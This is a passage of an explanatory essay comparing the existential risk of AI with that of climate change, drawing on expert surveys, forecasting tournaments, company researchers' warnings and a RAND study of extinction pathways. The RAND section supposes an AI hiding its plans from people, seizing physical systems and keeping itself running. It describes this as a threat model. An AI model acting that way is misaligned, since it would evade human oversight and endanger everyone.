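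Governments are not using these remedies fast enough, mostly for political reasons. Their pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, whereas UNEP's most ambitious path requires 45 per cent. AI poses an unsolved technical problem as well as a political one, because nobody has demonstrated a method for reliably controlling systems much more capable than today's. More money and determination can guarantee more solar panels, but they would only speed up the search for such a method, which might still fail.

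The Paris Agreement has no fines, and a country can leave it, as the United States did. But governments can check each other's reports against fuel sales and satellite measurements, so they know roughly how much each country emits. An AI treaty would need to limit something that outsiders can count. Chips and data centres are candidates, since analysts already estimate their numbers from sales figures and satellite images. The training compute of individual models would be harder to count because developers have become more secretive.

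## How likely and how severe each catastrophe is judged to be

Testing the sixth premise also requires a probability for each catastrophe. The climate estimate comes partly from physics. For AI, researchers mostly ask experts, forecasters and AI company staff how likely they think a catastrophe is. The answers range from a fraction of 1 per cent to near certainty, partly because people are answering different questions.

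### What people were asked

Ord made the best-known direct comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

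The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts from June to October 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 9 per cent. For extinction, the experts' median was 6 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. The main risk questions were about nuclear weapons, biology and AI, so the tournament produced no comparable figure for climate change.

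The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on its latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The general question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

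The newest expert figures are from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The table compares the median estimates for AI.

| Respondents | Harm | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
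| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 10% |
| Institute's expert panel, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 2% |
| Institute's expert panel, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 5% |

These numbers show no clear trend. Experts in 2026 gave a lower figure for 2100 than experts in 2022 did, although AI had improved a great deal in between. But the AI Impacts median doubled from the 5 per cent that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had reported a year earlier. Different people answered each time, so neither change shows that experts as a whole became more or less worried.

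The panel's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30 per cent in the slow one.

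The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. The experts' estimate was about 31 times the one they gave for an event that killed a tenth of humanity.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.3 per cent. The 272-expert study's broad definition of catastrophe helps explain the difference. It could mean a million deaths, very large financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and the study acknowledges that these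 harms might not be equally severe.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Some AI researchers gave much higher figures in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

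*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two other estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

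People can easily drop deadlines and conditions when they repeat such numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10 per cent by 2030 to an Anthropic researcher. This seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, which would more than double the yearly risk that Hubinger's statement implies.

Company researchers have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't, so their alarm is evidence of danger. But people often choose to work on alignment because they already think AI is dangerous, and those who speak publicly are not a random sample even of that group. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents company researchers. Portfolio notes that the survey drew its sample from published papers, and the leading companies publish less than they used to.

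### How someone arrives at 10 per cent

People who estimate the chance of extinction by AI rely on judgement because they have no measured law to calculate it from. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

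One common way to estimate the risk is to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The steps might be that developers build AI much more capable than people, that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, that people fail to stop it, and that the result is permanent. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the catastrophe is 41 per cent likely. At 50 per cent per step the figure is 6 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 0.16 per cent. The method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the probability given to each step is still a judgement.

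Wording also affects the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. The two questions are not identical, but a 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments shouldn't base costly policies on these numbers, because no validated method produces them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Their criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Governments still have to decide how to respond to a danger they can't quantify, and a decision to do nothing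 also relies on an unvalidated guess.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among researchers. But the models learned from much of the same text, including human estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

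The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the median forecast of four leading models. In September, that median was a 6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. Individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The institute trusts the method partly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. The benchmark scores only questions whose outcomes are known, so it provides little evidence of how well models can predict a catastrophe by 2050.

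### Why debate didn't bring forecasters together

The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the two groups stayed far apart. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

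The project counted an outcome as a catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed for at least a million years, with either a population below one million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The groups' answers were much closer when the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics evidently doubted that the catastrophe would be fast and final more than they doubted that AI could go badly wrong.

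They also started from different assumptions. Some reasoned from history, in which technologies have usually spread slowly, people have adapted, and no invention has ended humanity, while others reasoned from the idea of an agent more capable than people and saw no reason to treat history as a guide. Another year of AI progress without a catastrophe is consistent with both views. The 2026 panel disagreed more specifically about whether smaller disasters would push governments to take protective action before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

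Selection may also explain some of the gap. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may have brought the movement's assumptions to the tournament, or people who study the risk closely may tend to join the movement.

### A forecast nobody can score

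Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a track record the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if they don't, that outcome is still consistent with a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Waiting does little to show which forecast of extinction is right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 per cent chance over the next ten years, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives those ten years, the observer should still give the more pessimistic forecaster a 47 per cent chance of having been right.

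Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. In the 2026 survey, experts gave the 50-death event a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050. Assuming it would happen by then, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 15 per cent by 2031. A few dozen forecasts like this would show whether the panel is generally too worried or too relaxed about AI accidents, but not whether it is right about extinction.

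Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that what people want influences what they expect. She thinks AI forecasts differ so much because "we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. These views are in some tension, because if we are clueless, the superforecasters' good record on other questions is a weak reason to prefer their lower estimate.

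### The far end of climate risk

Climate scientists can check far more of their work than researchers who forecast AI catastrophes can. They compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, and epidemiologists estimate the effect of heat by comparing deaths on hot and ordinary days. Daniel Bressler used estimates of this kind in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) to project 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming passes 4°C, and 9 million if governments hold it to 2.4°C. UNEP projects warming between those two levels under current policies.

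These methods work less well for extreme warming. No society has lived through 5°C of global warming, so there are no observations of how many would collapse. Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI are both personal judgements, although he could draw on much better science for climate change.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that unlikely but extreme outcomes could account for most of the expected damage from climate change. He was concerned about "fat-tailed" probability distributions, in which the probability falls only slowly as values become more extreme. The table shows two invented distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, both with a 5 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C.

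| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 5% | 5% |
| 6°C | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 9°C | Under one in a billion | 0.3% |

In the fat-tailed case, each time the temperature doubles, its likelihood falls by a factor of 16. If each doubling also makes the damage more than 16 times worse, the rarest outcomes contribute the most to the expected damage, which has no upper limit. Weitzman called his version of this result a dismal theorem. In practice, humanity can't lose more than everything, so the expected damage is finite, but it depends on how much weight someone gives to that loss.

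The evidence has improved since Weitzman wrote. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling of CO2 causes between 2 and 5°C of warming, which makes the worst cases less likely. But Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists still study warming above 3°C too little relative to how likely it is. They described how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make each other worse, and noted that about 2 billion people could be living in extreme heat by 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows. They called for research into such outcomes but gave no probability of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists both climate change and AI among the causes that nobody can rule out.

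Weitzman's argument is the same as the usual one for worrying about AI, that a small probability of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for AI should accept it for climate change too.

### Three measures, different rankings

Which threat is larger depends on the measure. The table compares them by deaths so far, expected deaths for the rest of the century (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), and the chance of an existential catastrophe.

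| Measure | Climate change | AI | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | Many thousands at least | No known mass-casualty event outside warfare | Climate change |
| Expected deaths, 2027–2100 | 18.5 million | 16 to 82 million | Depends on the forecast |
| Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 0.1% | 10% | AI |

The climate figure for expected deaths is the World Health Organisation's estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year, extended over 74 years. The AI figure is a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, multiplied by the panel's probabilities for 2100, which are 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. The panel's overall probability of 5 per cent gives 41 million expected deaths.

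The two threats are equal on this measure if the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 2.3 per cent. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance just below that threshold, at 2.1 per cent, and the experts of 2026 put it above. The threshold would be lower if an AI catastrophe killed far more than a tenth of humanity, and it would rise to 10 per cent if climate deaths reached Bressler's 83 million. It could also be higher because the WHO estimate covers only a few causes of death and leaves out the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman and Kemp.

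*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, calls AI the most pressing problem partly because only a few thousand people focus on its most important dangers, far fewer than work on climate change. An extra person may therefore achieve more in AI even if the two threats are equally large, but the shortage of people doesn't show which threat is worse.

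### RAND's attempt to find a way to extinction

In 2025 Vermeer and his RAND colleagues approached the question without probabilities. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

RAND concluded that even if AI caused the launch of all the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive because humanity is so numerous and widely spread. It considered a pathogen a more plausible route to extinction, but a very hard one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 820,000 people alive, and an attacker would have to find those who had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming also seemed unlikely to cause extinction, but RAND thought that large quantities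 of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

To cause human extinction, an AI system would need a weapon, but it would also have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, hide its plans or persuade people to help, and keep itself running after humans were gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because something must also eliminate the scattered survivors, who may depend very little on modern infrastructure.

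These findings make accidental extinction look unlikely. They are less reassuring about an AI system that deliberately pursues extinction over years, because RAND could study only routes that people had thought of. The study also sets its threshold at extinction, so a nuclear war that left a few million survivors would not meet it.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument that AI is a greater threat than climate change predates the current alarm. Fortune (2023) reported Hinton's view that the threat of climate change doesn't compare with that of AI, though he said he wouldn't want to devalue climate change. Ord's 2026 judgement that AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity relies on estimates that nobody can check. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* suggests that religious ideas about the end of the world led Ord to overrate AI relative to climate change. Those ideas might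 explain why the claim appeals to people, but it could still be true.

Baum's gradual scenario, in which people automate everything and then something fails, avoids one weakness of the extinction argument because it doesn't require the AI to have goals. A slow process also gives people time to notice, but Baum told Harlan, speaking about climate change, that people tend to accept gradual changes as normal. The same habit could keep people from acting on his AI scenario.

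Stokes treats the deaths climate change already causes as proof that it is an existential threat. Those from heatwaves are good evidence that more people will die the same way, but weak evidence that warming could end humanity. That would require some further mechanism, as it would for AI.

Katherine Richardson, who studies planetary limits at the University of Copenhagen, makes a better case that climate change is an existential danger. She told Harlan that most human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures, so nobody knows whether people can thrive in a world 2 or 3°C warmer. She also warned that feedbacks could put warming beyond human control. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that climate risk is fully understood, but people could fail to thrive without going extinct. The same argument from uncertainty would also give people a reason to fear AI.

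Hattiangadi and colleagues consider the race to build data centres a greater danger than AGI. They dismiss the risk from AGI because nobody can say how to build it, but regard irreversible climate change as an existential risk. They accept this climate risk without the precise route to catastrophe that they ask for in the case of AGI.

For their ranking to hold, Hattiangadi and colleagues would also have to put the existential risk from AGI below about 1 in 50,000, or the existential risk from climate change far above Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000. If all data centres ran on coal at the level of use projected for 2030, they would add about 0.03°C by 2100, roughly 2 per cent of the warming still to come under current policies. If existential risk rises in proportion to warming, their share of the risk would be 2 per cent of Ord's figure, or about 1 in 50,000. Those few hundredths of a degree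 could matter more if they crossed a tipping point, but nobody knows that they would.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm treat AI as a catastrophic risk but consider the focus on extinction a distraction. They call for people to set out the actual pathways to disaster, and argue that software can do terrible damage without being conscious or autonomous. This shifts attention to harms that governments know something about, such as attacks with pathogens, and to measures governments can take without settling what AI will become.

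The essay criticises RAND for imagining an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet but couldn't make more warheads. A partial answer is that warheads need plutonium or enriched uranium, while ordinary chemical plants can make potent greenhouse gases. But the essay is right that RAND's conclusions depend on which powers it assumes the AI has.

It also points out that the high-profile incidents of 2026 involved models in training or testing, often with safeguards removed, and none involved a commercial product with reasonable safeguards. This is more reassuring about products than about the companies, where a loss of control would probably begin. Asking for pathways also has a limit. In 1900 nobody could have described a route to nuclear war, because physicists hadn't discovered fission. A list of known pathways is a good guide to which defences to build first, but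 it can't give the probability of a catastrophe that depends on an invention nobody has made.
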